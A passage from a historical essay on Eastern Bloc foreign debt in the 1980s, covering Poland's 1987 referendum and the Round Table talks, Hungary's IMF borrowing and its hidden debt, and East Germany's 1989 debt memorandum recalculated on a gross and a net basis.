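In the summer of 1986 Jaruzelski announced a "second stage" of economic reform that would loosen central planning, make room for private firms, and raise consumer prices by as much as 100 percent, with higher wages as compensation. Energy, coal and rents were to rise by 140 to 200 percent. The leadership feared an explosion of discontent. Skobelski concludes that it called a referendum mainly to win at least minimal acceptance of these measures, though it also hoped to divide Solidarity and quiet party hardliners. Przeperski writes in *Chciejstwo dyktatora, czyli referendum z 29 listopada 1987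 r.* that Jaruzelski insisted on the vote despite the doubts of his prime minister, Zbigniew Messner, and of Zdzisław Sadowski, the deputy prime minister responsible for the reform.

Poles voted in a referendum with two questions on 29 November 1987. The first asked whether they supported the full programme of economic recovery, knowing that it required two or three difficult years of rapid change. The second asked whether they favoured a "Polish model" of deep democratisation. Neither question mentioned prices, but the government had published its price plans two weeks earlier.

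A proposal needed the support of more than half of all eligible voters to pass. Mieczysław Rakowski, a senior party politician, called this rule stupid in his diary on polling day. Official turnout was 67.3 percent of 26.2 million eligible voters, though the opposition put it at 55 percent. Of those who voted, 66 percent said yes to the first question and 69 percent to the second. Both proposals failed because these votes amounted to 44.3 and 46.3 percent of the electorate. At the official turnout, each would have needed 74 percent of the votes cast.

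The next day Jaruzelski told the party's Secretariat that there should be no gloom, since most voters had backed reform. He would have won under an ordinary majority rule. But turnout was the lowest since the communists took power, according to The Press' *Polish Govt loses vote* (1987), and Solidarity had called for a boycott. The dissident Jacek Kuroń thought Poles were not against reforms but had "no confidence in those who are carrying them out". Party reports on public meetings before the vote support his view. People asked who would answer for the six years wasted on the first stage of reform, and some said the government was trying to shift responsibility onto society.

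Asking for consent also made the shortages worse. When the price plans appeared, people bought refrigerators, washing machines and anything else likely to go up in price. Sadowski had not foreseen this and afterwards called it an enormous mistake. The government had not needed anyone's agreement in 1982, but by 1987 it wanted agreement and so had to announce the increases in advance, which gave people time to buy before prices rose.

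### The strikes of 1988 and the decision to negotiate

The government went ahead with a slower version of the plan, and the first price increases took effect on 1 February 1988. The bankers' institute expected inflation of 40 to 45 percent for the year, but it reached 60 percent. Wages rose even faster, so the price increases did little to reduce demand. Strikes broke out in April so suddenly that they surprised even Solidarity's leaders, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989), and more followed in August. The public sympathised with the strikers but did not want to repeat the upheaval of 1980.

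On 21 August the Polish party's Politburo discussed opening talks with the opposition, and on 2 September it formally decided to open them. Józef Czyrek, the Politburo member who had proposed the talks, explained the decision to Gorbachev in Moscow on 23 September. The *Record of Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and Józef Czyrek*, a Soviet document translated by Svetlana Savranskaya, is among the best evidence of how the Polish leadership understood its position.

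Czyrek said that the party had meant to keep Messner's government, which parliament dismissed that month, until the end of the year. Events had moved faster, he said, "not even due to the strikes so much", but because the economy was deteriorating. Inflation had risen, the shops were emptier, and the official trade unions had turned against the government. He warned that if the party could not solve these problems, it would struggle to justify its right to lead. At the end of the meeting he asked Gorbachev to discuss Poland's debt with the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, because "the West Germans and the Americans hold the key to our debt".

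Gorbachev had just asked whether the Poles were panicking, so Czyrek had a reason to play down the strikes and present the talks as a considered response to economic trouble. But other records support what he said about the debt. After visiting Poland that November, Margaret Thatcher told parliament that Jaruzelski and Rakowski, by then prime minister, had told her they hoped for talks with the opposition and for British help with the debt (Hansard, 1988). In June 1989 a British minister explicitly linked the two, saying that economic adjustment was possible only with the people's full consent and that Britain would support both an IMF programme and another rescheduling (Hansard, 1989).

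The party planned to stay in power. Czyrek described a strategy of splitting the opposition and co-opting "the banner of Solidarity along with Wałęsa", the union's leader. The party would keep 40 percent of the seats in the Sejm and offer 20 percent to a "constructive" opposition, which would share responsibility for the government. He saw no substantial disagreement with the opposition over economic reform. Solidarity's endorsement could make austerity acceptable, which the party could not do on its own. The Round Table talks opened the following February, and the party did far worse in the resulting elections than Czyrek had expected.

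### Surviving eight years of insolvency

Poland could not pay its debts in 1981, yet the party stayed in power until 1989. This is the main difficulty for any claim that debt brought down the government. By some measures the debt burden had become lighter. The average interest rate on the debt fell from 10.9 percent in 1981 to 7.4 percent in 1987, and interest fell from 50 percent of export earnings to 44 percent. GDP passed its 1980 level in 1986.

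Households benefited less from the recovery, and the institute's yearly figures imply that private consumption per person in 1986 was still about 7 percent below its 1980 level. The government also could not keep getting by as it had, because it had already postponed its debt repayments, and under the 1987 agreements they were due to rise from $0.7 billion in 1988 to $1.5 billion in 1989 and $2.9 billion in 1990. Its reserves at the end of 1987 would have paid for about six weeks of imports. According to the Library of Congress, the hard-currency deficit grew from $0.4 billion in 1987 to $1.9 billion in 1989. Over the same period, Poland paid off most of its ruble debt to its Comecon partners by exporting more to them than it imported, but this did not help it repay its Western creditors.

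The government's other means of survival had been force. Galij-Skarbińska and Polak report that the authorities prepared for a state of emergency in 1988 but never declared one. A second crackdown would probably have brought back sanctions just as Poland needed new credit, and martial law had already shown that soldiers could impose higher prices without making factories competitive. Komornicka thinks it had also shown that the Soviet Union could not offer Poland a way out. She argues that by the 1980s officials who dealt with the West, such as bankers and foreign-trade experts, had gained influence and were less willing to preserve the system regardless of the consequences.

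Gorbachev's policy could explain the restraint just as well. Editorial commentary on the Czyrek document notes that the Polish leaders did not mention the Soviet Union in their August discussions, and infers that they no longer feared Soviet pressure. The omission could also mean that they no longer expected Soviet help. Either way, both the change in Moscow and the debt contributed to the decision to negotiate.

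Debt explains why the party wanted an agreement better than it explains why the party was defeated. Jaruzelski's government needed credit, but its creditors wanted austerity, and in 1987 it had failed to win public consent for austerity on its own. These pressures did not oblige it to hold partly free elections, and it badly misjudged how Poles would vote in them. The next government received the debt relief that Jaruzelski's had sought. In February 1990 the Paris Club eased the terms on $9.4 billion of Poland's debt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poland Wins Relaxation on Some of Its Debt* (1990), and in 1991 it agreed to cancel about half of what Poland owed to governments.

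## Hungary's reforms and dependence on new credit

Hungary owed more per person than Poland, and Csaba (1994), in *Hungary and the IMF*, counts it among the most indebted countries in the world per head. Apart from some arrears in 1982, it kept paying its creditors both before and after communist rule ended. Its communist leaders faced no movement like Solidarity and no wave of strikes, but debt still weakened them. They could repay old loans only by taking out new ones, so they had to keep the confidence of foreign lenders year after year.

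### The bargain under Kádár

János Kádár became party leader in 1956, as Soviet troops were crushing the revolution. Szajer argues in *Hungary* that Kádár's regime, installed by Soviet force, always struggled with its illegitimacy. It tried to make up for this with incomplete reforms and higher living standards.

Under the main reform, the New Economic Mechanism of 1968, firms decided what to make and which materials to use, although Tyson notes that the state still influenced their choices in other ways. According to the IMF's official history, the reform was also meant to make production follow demand and to bring the exchange rate close to a market level. The reform soon lost ground because opponents inside the system disliked the income gaps it created. In 1973 the government placed the fifty largest industrial companies under the special attention of central management.

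Households kept more of their gains. Many Hungarians earned extra money in the second economy, which included private work outside their state jobs. Tyson cites an estimate that it accounted for a fifth or more of total output. In January 1982 the government gave small businesses more freedom. Germuska (2025), in *Reform in Exchange for Credit?*, thinks these businesses helped prevent unrest by putting goods in the shops and giving people a second income when state wages stagnated. Hungary had no substantial protests until 1989.

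### Borrowing after 1973

According to *Double Deficit in Hungary in the 1970's and 1980's* (Giday, 2020), changes in world prices in 1974 worsened Hungary's terms of trade with the West by 20 percent, adding $300 million a year to its import bill. The government kept domestic fuel and material prices unchanged and spent 40 billion forints on import subsidies that year alone. Public spending rose from about 54 percent of GDP to more than 60 percent. To pay for the more expensive imports, the National Bank of Hungary borrowed abroad and passed most of the money on to the state budget.

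Very little of this spending helped repay the loans. Ede Bakó, a managing director of the bank, later calculated that only 6 percent of investment had gone into projects that would raise exports. At the end of 1977 a senior colleague, Miklós Pulai, warned the bank's board that the debt would reach $8 billion within a year, a level at which the country risked financial collapse. It reached $9.4 billion, of which $4.3 billion was short-term. NATO's estimate for the end of 1979 was only $8 billion, so Western governments were badly underestimating the debt.

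In March 1979 Kádár asked Brezhnev to let Hungary join the IMF and the World Bank. Brezhnev refused, and the Hungarian government turned to austerity. It raised consumer prices by 16 percent that summer, and real wages stayed below their earlier level for two or three years. Giday observes that Hungary's trade balance improved markedly only after price rises as steep as this one.

### The rescue of 1982

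Kádár appealed to the Soviet Union once more in July 1981, asking for a loan and for oil deliveries not to be cut. He got neither, and in September the party leadership decided to apply to the IMF. János Fekete, a central banker who had kept discreet contacts with the IMF since the 1960s, delivered the application in Washington on 4 November. The government announced it on the radio the same day without warning Moscow, which did not retaliate.

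After Poland and Romania had failed to pay, Western banks pulled out of Hungary all at once, and by March 1982 it had almost no foreign exchange left, according to the IMF's *The Crisis Erupts*. Fekete turned to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), where he had represented Hungary for many years. He asked for $500 million, although Hungary had no gold to offer as security and the Soviet Union would no longer lend it any. The president of the BIS, Fritz Leutwiler, telephoned the head of the IMF, who said he fully expected Hungary to qualify for IMF credit within months. Leutwiler used that answer to persuade Western central banks to lend. The loans were small, but news of them calmed the markets.

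Hungary joined the IMF on 6 May 1982. It had to pay part of its membership subscription in hard currency, and had so little that China contributed $100 million. The table lists the emergency loans and the IMF credits of the 1980s.

| Date | Lender | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March and May 1982 | Central banks, through the BIS | $100 million and $110 million | Expired by December 1982 |
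| September 1982 | Central banks, through the BIS | $300 million | Helped Hungary clear its arrears |
| December 1982 | IMF | $520 million, plus $79 million for lost export income | Hungary drew the full amount |
| January 1984 | IMF | $440 million | Completed in 1984 |
| May 1988 | IMF | $365 million | Hungary missed its targets and the IMF withheld the last payment |

In return for the first credit, the IMF wanted Hungary to devalue the forint, raise interest rates and prices, cut subsidies and reduce the population's real income by 4 percent. The Hungarians could not avoid bankruptcy without the IMF, but they knew the fund did not want to cause a political crisis in Budapest. They used this in the negotiations to keep the most unpopular measures out of the letter of intent, which sets out a borrower's promises. The World Bank also lent more than $1.5 billion for industry, energy, transport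 and telecommunications, on stricter conditions.

### Why Hungary kept paying and what it cost

Hungary started with less debt relative to its exports than Poland, and it applied for help at a better time. Poland had asked the BIS for a similar loan in 1981, but the central banks showed little enthusiasm, and martial law ended the discussion. Hungary's government could also raise prices without provoking strikes, so creditors had some reason to believe its promises.

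By the late 1980s, Hungary's reliance on bonds made it hard for the country to stop paying its debts. *Fabulous Spy Games* (2021) argues that Hungary could not reschedule because 90 percent of its loans came from bonds. Bondholders are scattered and much harder to gather for negotiations than banks. But the 90 percent figure looks too high, since bonds supplied DM 600 million of the DM 1 billion that Hungary raised in West Germany in 1988, and syndicated bank loans and other credits supplied the rest.

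Interest cost Hungary about $1 billion a year after 1979. Giday's figures suggest that it needed a hard-currency trade surplus of 3 to 4 percent of GDP every year to keep its debt from growing, and it did not achieve this. In a 1993 study, the National Bank calculated that foreign credit brought a net $3 billion into the economy between 1973 and 1978, and that a net $2 billion flowed out between 1979 and 1989. Over the whole period Hungary gained only $1 billion of extra resources and paid $11 billion in interest. It must have covered most of that interest with new loans.

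As elsewhere in the bloc, much of the austerity came from cuts to investment. Public investment fell by 5 percent of GDP in the five years after 1979, while the government protected pensions and family benefits. Once the banks were lending again, Kádár wanted to show people something better than austerity, and in March 1985 a party congress approved his programme for faster growth. The plan for that year was a current account surplus of $300 million, but the account went deep into deficit, and in 1986 the deficit reached $1.49 billion.

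Part of the trouble was that Hungarian firms were using Western loans to produce for the East. Materials and parts bought with hard currency made up 15 to 17 percent of the value of Hungary's exports to Comecon countries, which paid in rubles. As a result, Hungary went from a net debt of $847 million in non-convertible currencies in 1982 to a net claim of $875 million in 1989, according to figures in Nagy (1999). Meanwhile, its hard-currency debt almost doubled between 1985 and 1987.

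### The hidden debt

Hungary's published debt figures were false for about fifteen years. In the late 1970s the National Bank set up a system to keep foreign creditors informed, and Bakó wrote that its reports had to make the economy look as good as possible. According to the bank's official history, which Germuska cites, the reported debt at the end of 1980 was $2.1 billion too low. Miklós Németh, who became prime minister in November 1988, put the gap in 1981 at about $3 billion.

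Hungarian officials understated the government's debts and overstated its reserves. IMF membership made this deception harder because the IMF required complete monetary statistics, so officials also had to adjust the banking figures and the balance of payments to make everything add up.

Internal documents show how officials chose the figures they reported. On 27 December 1985 József Marjai, the deputy prime minister in charge of economic policy, met Fekete and Mátyás Timár, the two top officials of the National Bank. The current account deficit had reached $802 million by the end of November. The bankers thought the IMF would not accept a result so far from the plan, so Marjai decided to report a deficit of just under $500 million. He also pointed out that the gap between the real and published data was still widening.

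The following summer the BIS published figures showing $234 million more in short-term loans to Hungary than Hungary had admitted. The National Bank's staff told Marjai that the real gap was much larger. The government's internal records showed $2.5 billion more debt than its public accounts. Loans were becoming harder to hide as Western statistics improved, so the staff suggested exaggerating what foreigners owed Hungary instead, which would make the net debt look smaller.

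The heads of the central bank and of its international department therefore knew, as did Marjai. The party leadership had seen alarming figures in 1978 and 1979, but it is less clear how much they knew later. The government did not tell parliament.

In the autumn of 1989, after agreeing to hold free elections, the government admitted that Hungary had deliberately misreported its data since the IMF membership talks. It confessed before anyone had discovered the misreporting, but accounts differ on how. According to the IMF's history, officials feared that the end of secrecy would expose them. Ferenc Bartha, the governor of the National Bank, told a visiting IMF official over lunch on a Saturday and telephoned the IMF's managing director on the Monday. Németh recalled telling Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, on 17 November, and said that Delors undertook to inform the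 IMF. On 21 November Németh told parliament that the gross debt would reach or slightly exceed $20 billion by the end of the year.

The IMF concluded that Hungary would not have qualified for several payments under each of its three programmes if it had reported correct data. The Fund made Hungary repay the disputed sums still outstanding before lending again. Hungary's reputation as a reliable debtor had rested partly on false figures, and an honest report in 1982 would have made the rescue harder to arrange.

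### Creditors and the changes of 1987–89

Reform advanced only when credit was short. In the autumn of 1982 the party set up a board to draft reforms that would satisfy creditors. By the time it reported a year later, the danger of bankruptcy had passed. Most of the party's leaders supported its proposals, but Kádár rejected them. Helen Junz, a senior IMF official, complained in 1984 that almost every major step towards a freer economy came with new controls. When she returned in October 1986, some officials told her that there was no hurry and others that the situation was hopeless. She promised Marjai that she would write as kind a report as she could, but warned him that she could not stray too far from reality.

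The World Bank had more success because it worked with Hungarian reformers. In 1985 they drew up a plan called the Matrix, named for its layout as a table. It covered eleven areas, including taxes, banking and the closure of failing firms. Some of its ideas were Hungarian and several years old. Officials had discussed separating commercial banking from the central bank since 1979, but the proposal entered the reform programme only under pressure from the World Bank.

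Japanese banks had been lending generously to Hungary, but by the summer of 1987 they had stopped, and Hungary had to go back to the IMF. Károly Grósz, who became prime minister that June, promised gradual change. The IMF's representatives rejected gradualism in October, and in November an outline of a three-year reform programme arrived from Washington. The new banking system was already in place. In 1988 a new tax system introduced a personal income tax and value added tax and lowered the tax on companies. Before the reform, the state had been handing about a third of what it collected from the economy back to firms. The tax reform brought households 16 percent inflation and another lasting fall in real wages.

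The IMF approved its loan in May 1988, the same month the party removed Kádár. There is no sign that any creditor asked for his removal. He was 75, and his growth programme had failed. Still, Germuska considers Kádár's resistance the biggest obstacle to the reforms that lenders wanted, and the need for new credit must have strengthened the colleagues who wanted him gone. Németh, who succeeded Grósz as prime minister that November, introduced stronger market measures, but Hungary still missed the IMF's targets by so much that the IMF withheld the last $60 to $70 million in May 1989.

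Historians disagree about how much the lenders achieved. Germuska argues that the reformers could not have overcome the party's conservatives without the lenders, but reports that Csaba doubted the Washington institutions had much influence. The stop-and-go record supports Germuska on economic reform. That argument does not extend to multiparty elections, because the IMF's conditions concerned budgets, prices and subsidies. The opposition inherited the same constraint and did not consider suspending payments realistic, even before it knew the true size of the debt.

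### Did West German credit open the border?

On 10 September 1989 Hungary announced that it would let East Germans leave for Austria. A month later the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, wrote to Németh that Hungary could count on DM 1 billion in loans. The timing has led people to suspect that West Germany bought the opening of the border.

Kohl and Németh had met on 25 August at Gymnich castle near Bonn, together with their foreign ministers. According to the West German foreign minister's record (Genscher (1989), in *Vermerk des Bundesministers Genscher über das Gespräch des Bundeskanzlers Kohl*), Németh said that the opposition was blaming the party for everything, which he admitted was not entirely unfounded, and that reformers were fighting for control of the party. Kohl later recalled asking whether Hungary wanted anything in return for opening the border, and Németh replying that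 Hungary did not sell people. Neither man would have wanted to admit to a sale, so their word cannot settle whether there was one. Hungary told East Germany that it had no other choice. In a report to his minister on 10 September, the East German ambassador tried to judge whether this claim was sincere (Vehres (1989), in *Letter from GDR Ambassador to Hungary, Gerd Vehres, to Foreign Minister*).

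West German credit began before the refugees arrived. Hungary asked the Bavarian leader Franz Josef Strauss for help in December 1986, and West German banks lent it DM 1 billion in October 1987. In June 1989 the federal government added DM 500 million, and the states of Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg offered to guarantee DM 500 million more. Kohl told President Bush that he hoped the money would encourage political reform and economic opening to the West. The DM 1 billion in his October letter also combined federal and state loans, so it appears to be the same package. If so, opening the border did not increase the sum West Germany had already offered, although it may have turned the states' offer into a firm commitment.

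DM 1 billion was about $530 million, roughly half a year's interest on Hungary's debt. That would not have rescued the country, so an explicit sale seems unlikely. But it was about eight times what the IMF had withheld in May, and Hungary had good reason to want Kohl's goodwill. West German banks had been among its most important lenders since the early 1980s, and East Germany, which needed hard currency itself, could offer nothing comparable for keeping the border closed.

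## East Germany's debt and what its leaders believed about it

East Germany could not offer Hungary more money than Kohl did because it was short of West German marks itself. On 31 October 1989, seven weeks after Hungary let the refugees through, the head of the State Planning Commission, Gerhard Schürer, told the Politburo that the country was close to insolvency. His figure for the debt was more than twice what Germany's central bank later calculated. The leaders acted on the figure they had, so what they believed about the debt matters almost as much as its actual size.

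### Homes, subsidies and borrowed money

When Honecker took over the ruling Socialist Unity Party in 1971, he promised new housing, stable prices and fuller shops, a policy the party called the "unity of economic and social policy". Malycha (2011) argues in *Ungeschminkte Wahrheiten* that it was mainly meant to secure the party's hold on power. Honecker and most of the Politburo had ended the economic reforms of the 1960s, and they now relied on social benefits rather than modern industry to make their rule acceptable. They knew the economy would struggle to pay for these benefits.

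People did benefit considerably from the programme. In the memorandum for the October meeting, *Analyse der ökonomischen Lage der DDR mit Schlußfolgerungen*, Schürer, Beil and colleagues (1989) counted more than three million homes built or renovated since 1970, enough for over half the population. In the late 1980s, state spending on subsidies and benefits was still growing by about 7 percent a year, while national income grew by 3.6 percent.

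The state funded much of this by investing a smaller share of national income in factories and other productive parts of the economy. That share fell from 16.1 percent in 1970 to 9.9 percent in 1988, while other investment, including housing, held steady at about 9 percent. But the state put its housing money into new estates and neglected repairs, so thousands of older flats in cities such as Leipzig and Görlitz were no longer fit to live in.

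Western loans paid for another part. Between 1971 and 1980 East Germany imported 21 billion valutamarks (VM) more from the non-socialist world than it exported there. The valutamark was an accounting unit for foreign trade, equal to one West German mark. According to Malycha, the debt grew from about 2 billion VM in 1970 to more than 22 billion in 1979. Not all of the loans bought consumer goods, but importing machines and grain on credit could also let the country keep more of its own output at home. Schürer and colleagues admitted that social policy since 1971 had not rested entirely on the country's own work.

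Schürer warned as early as November 1972 that Western debt could lead to acute payment difficulties. The Politburo passed resolutions over the years to reduce or halve the debt but never carried them out. In April 1978 Honecker and two colleagues sent back the planners' draft for 1979 because it supposedly ignored the balance of payments. All three men had helped create the problem and were unwilling to give up the spending that caused it.

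In 1979 the Politburo considered the obvious remedy, raising prices. It dropped the plan after the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, warned that increases could set off "counter-revolutionary" disturbances. According to Hertle, in *Die DDR an die Sowjetunion verkaufen?*, the leaders then also refused to move investment back into industry. Unlike Poland's government, they never tested whether people would accept higher prices. Instead, they borrowed to pay the interest.

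### The payments crisis of 1982

By 1981 East Germany's repayments and interest came to 160 percent of its export earnings in the West. Then banks stopped lending to it and the rest of the region after Poland failed to pay, and the Soviet Union cut its oil deliveries. In the first three months of 1982 East Germany had to find 5.3 billion VM.

A Stasi study of January 1982, which Hertle published in extracts, put the country's liabilities at 30.5 billion VM more than its claims abroad, up from 24.5 billion a year earlier. Most of the rise came about because officials had raised the accounting value of a dollar from 1.80 to 2.40 VM. At the old exchange rate, the debt would have been 25.6 billion.

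The government sold whatever it could for cash, often at a loss. For the first half of 1982 it took 68,500 refrigerators, 10,000 bicycles and nearly all the motorcycles out of the supply meant for its own citizens and sent them west. It also sold stocks it kept for disasters and war. The reserve for industry had already run out of cotton, meat and rye.

Oil products brought in more. East Germany bought Soviet crude at Comecon prices, refined it, and sold petrol, diesel and heating oil in the West, where buyers paid immediately or soon after. Stasi experts calculated that two million tons of crude earned about 900 million VM a year this way. When Soviet deliveries fell from 19 to about 17 million tons, the government protected these exports and made the domestic economy absorb the entire cut. Boilers that had burned heating oil switched to natural gas and to lignite, the soft brown coal East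 Germany mined in large quantities.

According to the planners, export surpluses kept the debt at about 28 billion VM from 1980 to 1986. Then world oil prices fell, but Comecon based its price for Soviet crude on a five-year average of world prices, so it stayed above the world price for several years. From 1986 to 1988, export surpluses totaled only about 1 billion VM, while interest and other credit costs came to 13 billion.

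Emergency selling also had effects that do not appear in the trade figures. Volze (1999), in *Entstehung, Bewältigung und Folgen der Devisenverschuldung der DDR*, concludes that the government kept the country solvent regardless of the losses and did serious, lasting damage to the economy. Money spent on replacing heating oil was not available for replacing old machines. By 1988 East German industry had written off 53.8 percent of the value of its equipment, up from 47.1 percent in 1975.

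### The West German credits of 1983–84

In June 1983 Honecker sent Alexander Schalck-Golodkowski to see Franz Josef Strauss, the Bavarian leader who later helped Hungary. Schalck ran KoKo (Kommerzielle Koordinierung), an organisation that earned hard currency through trade outside the plan. He threatened that if West Germany restricted trade, East Germany would close itself off and solve its problems within Comecon.

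The threat may not have been pure bluff. The Stasi study had proposed that the Soviet Union take over about 20 billion VM of East Germany's debt. East Germany would repay it in goods by the end of 1987 and give up most of its Western trade. But there is no evidence that anyone raised this with Moscow, which was short of hard currency itself. Schürer first saw the study more than twenty years later and called the idea "absolute idiocy". In August 1982 Brezhnev told Honecker that nobody was thinking of ending economic relations with capitalist countries altogether. Honecker had no alternative to the West, though Strauss could not be sure of that.

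West German banks lent East Germany DM 1 billion in 1983 and DM 950 million in 1984. The federal government guaranteed both loans, taking as security the lump sum it paid East Germany for the use of the transit roads to West Berlin. East Germany received another DM 1 billion with less publicity. DM 300 million of it came from a new settlement of postal charges. The rest was payment for releasing 4,905 political prisoners, at about DM 95,000 each, and for allowing more than 45,000 citizens to emigrate in 1984 and 1985, at DM 5,000 each.

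East Germany deposited most of this money in Western banks. Borrowing DM 1 billion and putting it in a bank raises gross debt by DM 1 billion and leaves net debt unchanged. The borrower loses a little every year because loans cost more than deposits earn, but other lenders see that the country can meet its next payments and become willing to renew their own loans. DM 3 billion was only about a tenth of the debt, yet Hertle credits it with restoring East Germany's standing in the financial markets. Because of the deposits, gross debt was from then on a poor guide to how much trouble the country was in.

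No formal agreement tied the credits to political concessions. But East Germany made travel and visits easier, and by the end of 1985 it had removed the automatic guns and shrapnel mines from the border. A United Nations convention already obliged it to remove them, so the credits may only have sped up their removal.

West Germany also paid East Germany every year for roads, post and access to Berlin. Volze calculates that these politically motivated payments equalled 12 to 50 percent of East Germany's hard-currency export earnings, depending on the year. No other government in the bloc had a comparable income. East Germany's leaders learned that they could sell concessions over people and borders, and they tried to do so again in 1989.

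### What the leaders knew

Historians disagree about whether Honecker's circle knew the real state of the economy. In Malycha's account, everyone from the planners to Honecker knew, and Honecker vetoed every remedy. But the Stasi's economists complained in 1982 that officials had misled the leading party bodies about it for years.

Honecker certainly knew that the debt was large, but there is also good evidence that he was misled about efforts to reduce it. Brezhnev lectured him about the debt in the Crimea in August 1981, and that same month the Politburo resolved to halve it by 1985. On 20 August, Günter Mittag, the party secretary in charge of the economy, wrote to Honecker that the ministers would meet the year's Western export plan to within 120 million VM. Contracts worth 2.2 billion VM were still missing at the time, and the final shortfall was 2.1 billion.

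The Stasi did little to correct this. Its economic department had excellent sources, but Malycha finds that the ministry's reports to the party leadership dealt mostly with breakdowns in particular factories and the managers to blame for them. Erich Mielke, the minister, did not want to burden Honecker with the truth. Nobody has established whether anyone besides Mielke and his deputy read the frank studies of 1980 and 1982.

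Schürer tried again in April 1988, this time in a letter to Honecker. He proposed cutting subsidies and shifting investment from microelectronics to machine building, whose products had some chance of selling in the West. Microelectronics was Mittag's favourite project. East German chips cost several times the world price, and by 1989 the state was spending more than 3 billion marks a year to subsidise their use and export. Honecker passed the letter to Mittag, who replied that Schürer was questioning the decisions of party congresses. In May the Politburo sided with Mittag.

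The letter probably could not have saved much. Schürer and colleagues wrote in October 1989 that the country could still have fixed its payments problem in 1985, with great effort, but no longer could. The rejection matters more because it gave anyone who saw how the Politburo treated its own chief planner a reason to keep quiet for another year.

On 28 September 1989 Schürer and several colleagues warned in a secret paper that missing the export targets would now "inevitably" mean insolvency. Busch quotes it in *Die Währungsunion am 1. Juli 1990* as one of two such warnings that autumn, the other being the memorandum.

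### The memorandum of 30 October 1989

Honecker and Mittag fell from power in mid-October. The new leader, Egon Krenz, asked for a frank account of the economy, and Schürer wrote one with Schalck, the foreign trade minister Gerhard Beil, the finance minister Ernst Höfner and the chief statistician Arno Donda. They made 37 copies, with instructions to destroy them by the end of the year.

Schürer and colleagues put the debt at 49 billion VM, about four times the exports of 1989, which implies exports of roughly 12 billion VM. Interest and other credit costs alone would exceed 8 billion VM in 1990, or about two-thirds of what the country earned in the West. The debt-service ratio, which also includes loan repayments, was 150 percent, so about 18 billion VM fell due in 1989. They gave 25 percent as the level that lenders considered safe.

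For 1990 they expected an export surplus of 0.3 to 0.5 billion VM. The debt equation then gives:

49 + 8.4 − 0.4 = 57 billion VM

That is the figure in the memorandum, with 8.4 standing for "over 8". To stay solvent, they estimated, the country needed much larger surpluses.

| Billion VM | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required export surplus | 2.0 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 11.3 |
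| Debt at year-end | 55.5 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 | 57.0 |

These surpluses would have totaled 44 billion VM over six years, after which the country would have owed 8 billion more than at the start. The 1995 surplus would have been nearly as large as all the exports of 1989, and the five officials saw no realistic way of achieving it.

Just stopping the debt from growing in 1990 would have taken output worth 30 billion East German marks. East German officials equated this with a 25 to 30 percent cut in living standards, which they said would make the country "ungovernable". Even this sacrifice might not have helped, because the economy could not make enough goods that Westerners would buy.

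Exporting had become very expensive. Busch reports that in 1971 East Germany spent about two of its own marks to earn one West German mark. By the end it spent 4.40. At that rate, 30 billion East German marks would bring in 6.8 billion VM, which is close to the expected growth in the debt.

The figure of 25 to 30 percent is harder to reproduce. A Stasi general, Alfred Kleine, told his staff that same week that 500 billion marks was two years' national income. If about a fifth of that income went into investment, as the 1989 plan intended, people and public services consumed nearly 200 billion a year, and 30 billion is only 15 percent of that. The higher figure makes sense if the officials counted only the goods that households bought. The supply of those goods was growing by about 4 percent a year, and a year's growth was worth less than the 5 billion marks of interest on savings, so the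 total supply was worth at most about 125 billion. Thirty billion is roughly a quarter of that. At least in this calculation, cheap rents and free health care would have survived, so "living standards" overstates the cut.

### Recalculating the debt

In 1999 the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, published a reconstruction of East Germany's balance of payments. Busch cites it for a debt of 19.9 billion VM at the end of 1989. Earlier estimates were higher. A speaker in East Germany's parliament, the Volkskammer (1990), put the foreign debt at 125 billion East German marks, or about 28 billion VM at 4.40 to one. An article in Zwie-Gespräch (1995) put the debt to the West at about 30 billion.

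The figures differ mainly because one is gross and the other is net. The 49 billion was East Germany's debt before subtracting most of what it held abroad, about 29 billion VM, largely deposits in Western banks. KoKo controlled a good part of this money, and its accounts lay outside the plan.

Schalck ran KoKo and signed the memorandum, so he must have known that large reserves were missing from it. Honecker and Mittag, to whom he answered, knew at least that such funds existed. In 1981 Honecker had personally arranged for "special" hard-currency income to fill the gap in the five-year plan. Both men had lost their posts by the time Schürer presented his figures, which most of the Politburo had no way to check. It is less clear how much Schürer knew. He had worked on the balance of payments for years, so he can hardly have thought that the country had no reserves, but he may not have known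 how large KoKo's were.

The result depends on both the debt figure and the interest rate. Costs of 8 billion VM on a debt of 49 billion come to more than 16 percent, over twice the average rate Poland was paying in 1987, so the officials must have included substantial costs besides ordinary interest. The table repeats their calculation for 1990 at an assumed rate of 8 percent, first on the gross debt and then on the net debt, with exports kept at 12.25 billion VM and the surplus at 0.4 billion.

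| | Memorandum | Gross debt at 8% | Net debt at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, billion VM | 49 | 49 | 19.9 |
| Debt relative to exports | 4.0 times | 4.0 times | 1.6 times |
| Yearly cost, billion VM | over 8 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Cost as share of exports | 65% | 32% | 13% |
| Growth in debt, billion VM | 8 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Output needed to stop it, billion marks | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Share of household goods | 24% | 12% | 4% |

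The figures in the last column are rough and probably a little too optimistic, since deposits earn less than loans cost. Even so, a government could survive an unpleasant budget that gave up 4 percent of its consumer goods, but not one that gave up a quarter of them.

### Was East Germany insolvent?

East Germany was not insolvent in the ordinary sense, because it paid its debts when they were due. Volze states flatly that acute insolvency neither caused nor accompanied the events of 1989. Busch quotes Siegfried Wenzel, a former planning official, who insisted that the country met every foreign bill until it adopted the West German mark on 1 July 1990. Wenzel had an interest in defending his former employer's reputation, but Busch, who is critical of the East German economy, agrees that it serviced its foreign debts on time.

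The debt-service ratio of 150 percent did not prove that East Germany was unable to pay its debts. The ratio had been 160 percent in 1981, and the country survived both that and a credit stop with much smaller reserves. If most of the 29 billion VM in reserves was available at short notice, it would have covered repayments and interest at the 1989 level for about a year and a half, even if every bank had refused to renew its loans.

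Net debt is a limited measure, though, because creditors must be paid on particular dates and lend to a country partly because it has deposits. A government that starts to spend those deposits may frighten banks into withdrawing their credit. East Germany also still depended on new loans. Schürer and his colleagues calculated that its planned hard-currency income for 1989 covered only 35 percent of its hard-currency spending. It was solvent as long as the banks remained confident, and they had less reason to be confident each week in the autumn of 1989.

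East Germany had a serious debt problem but seems to have had some time to deal with it, though its leaders believed they had almost none.

### People leaving and the talks with Bonn

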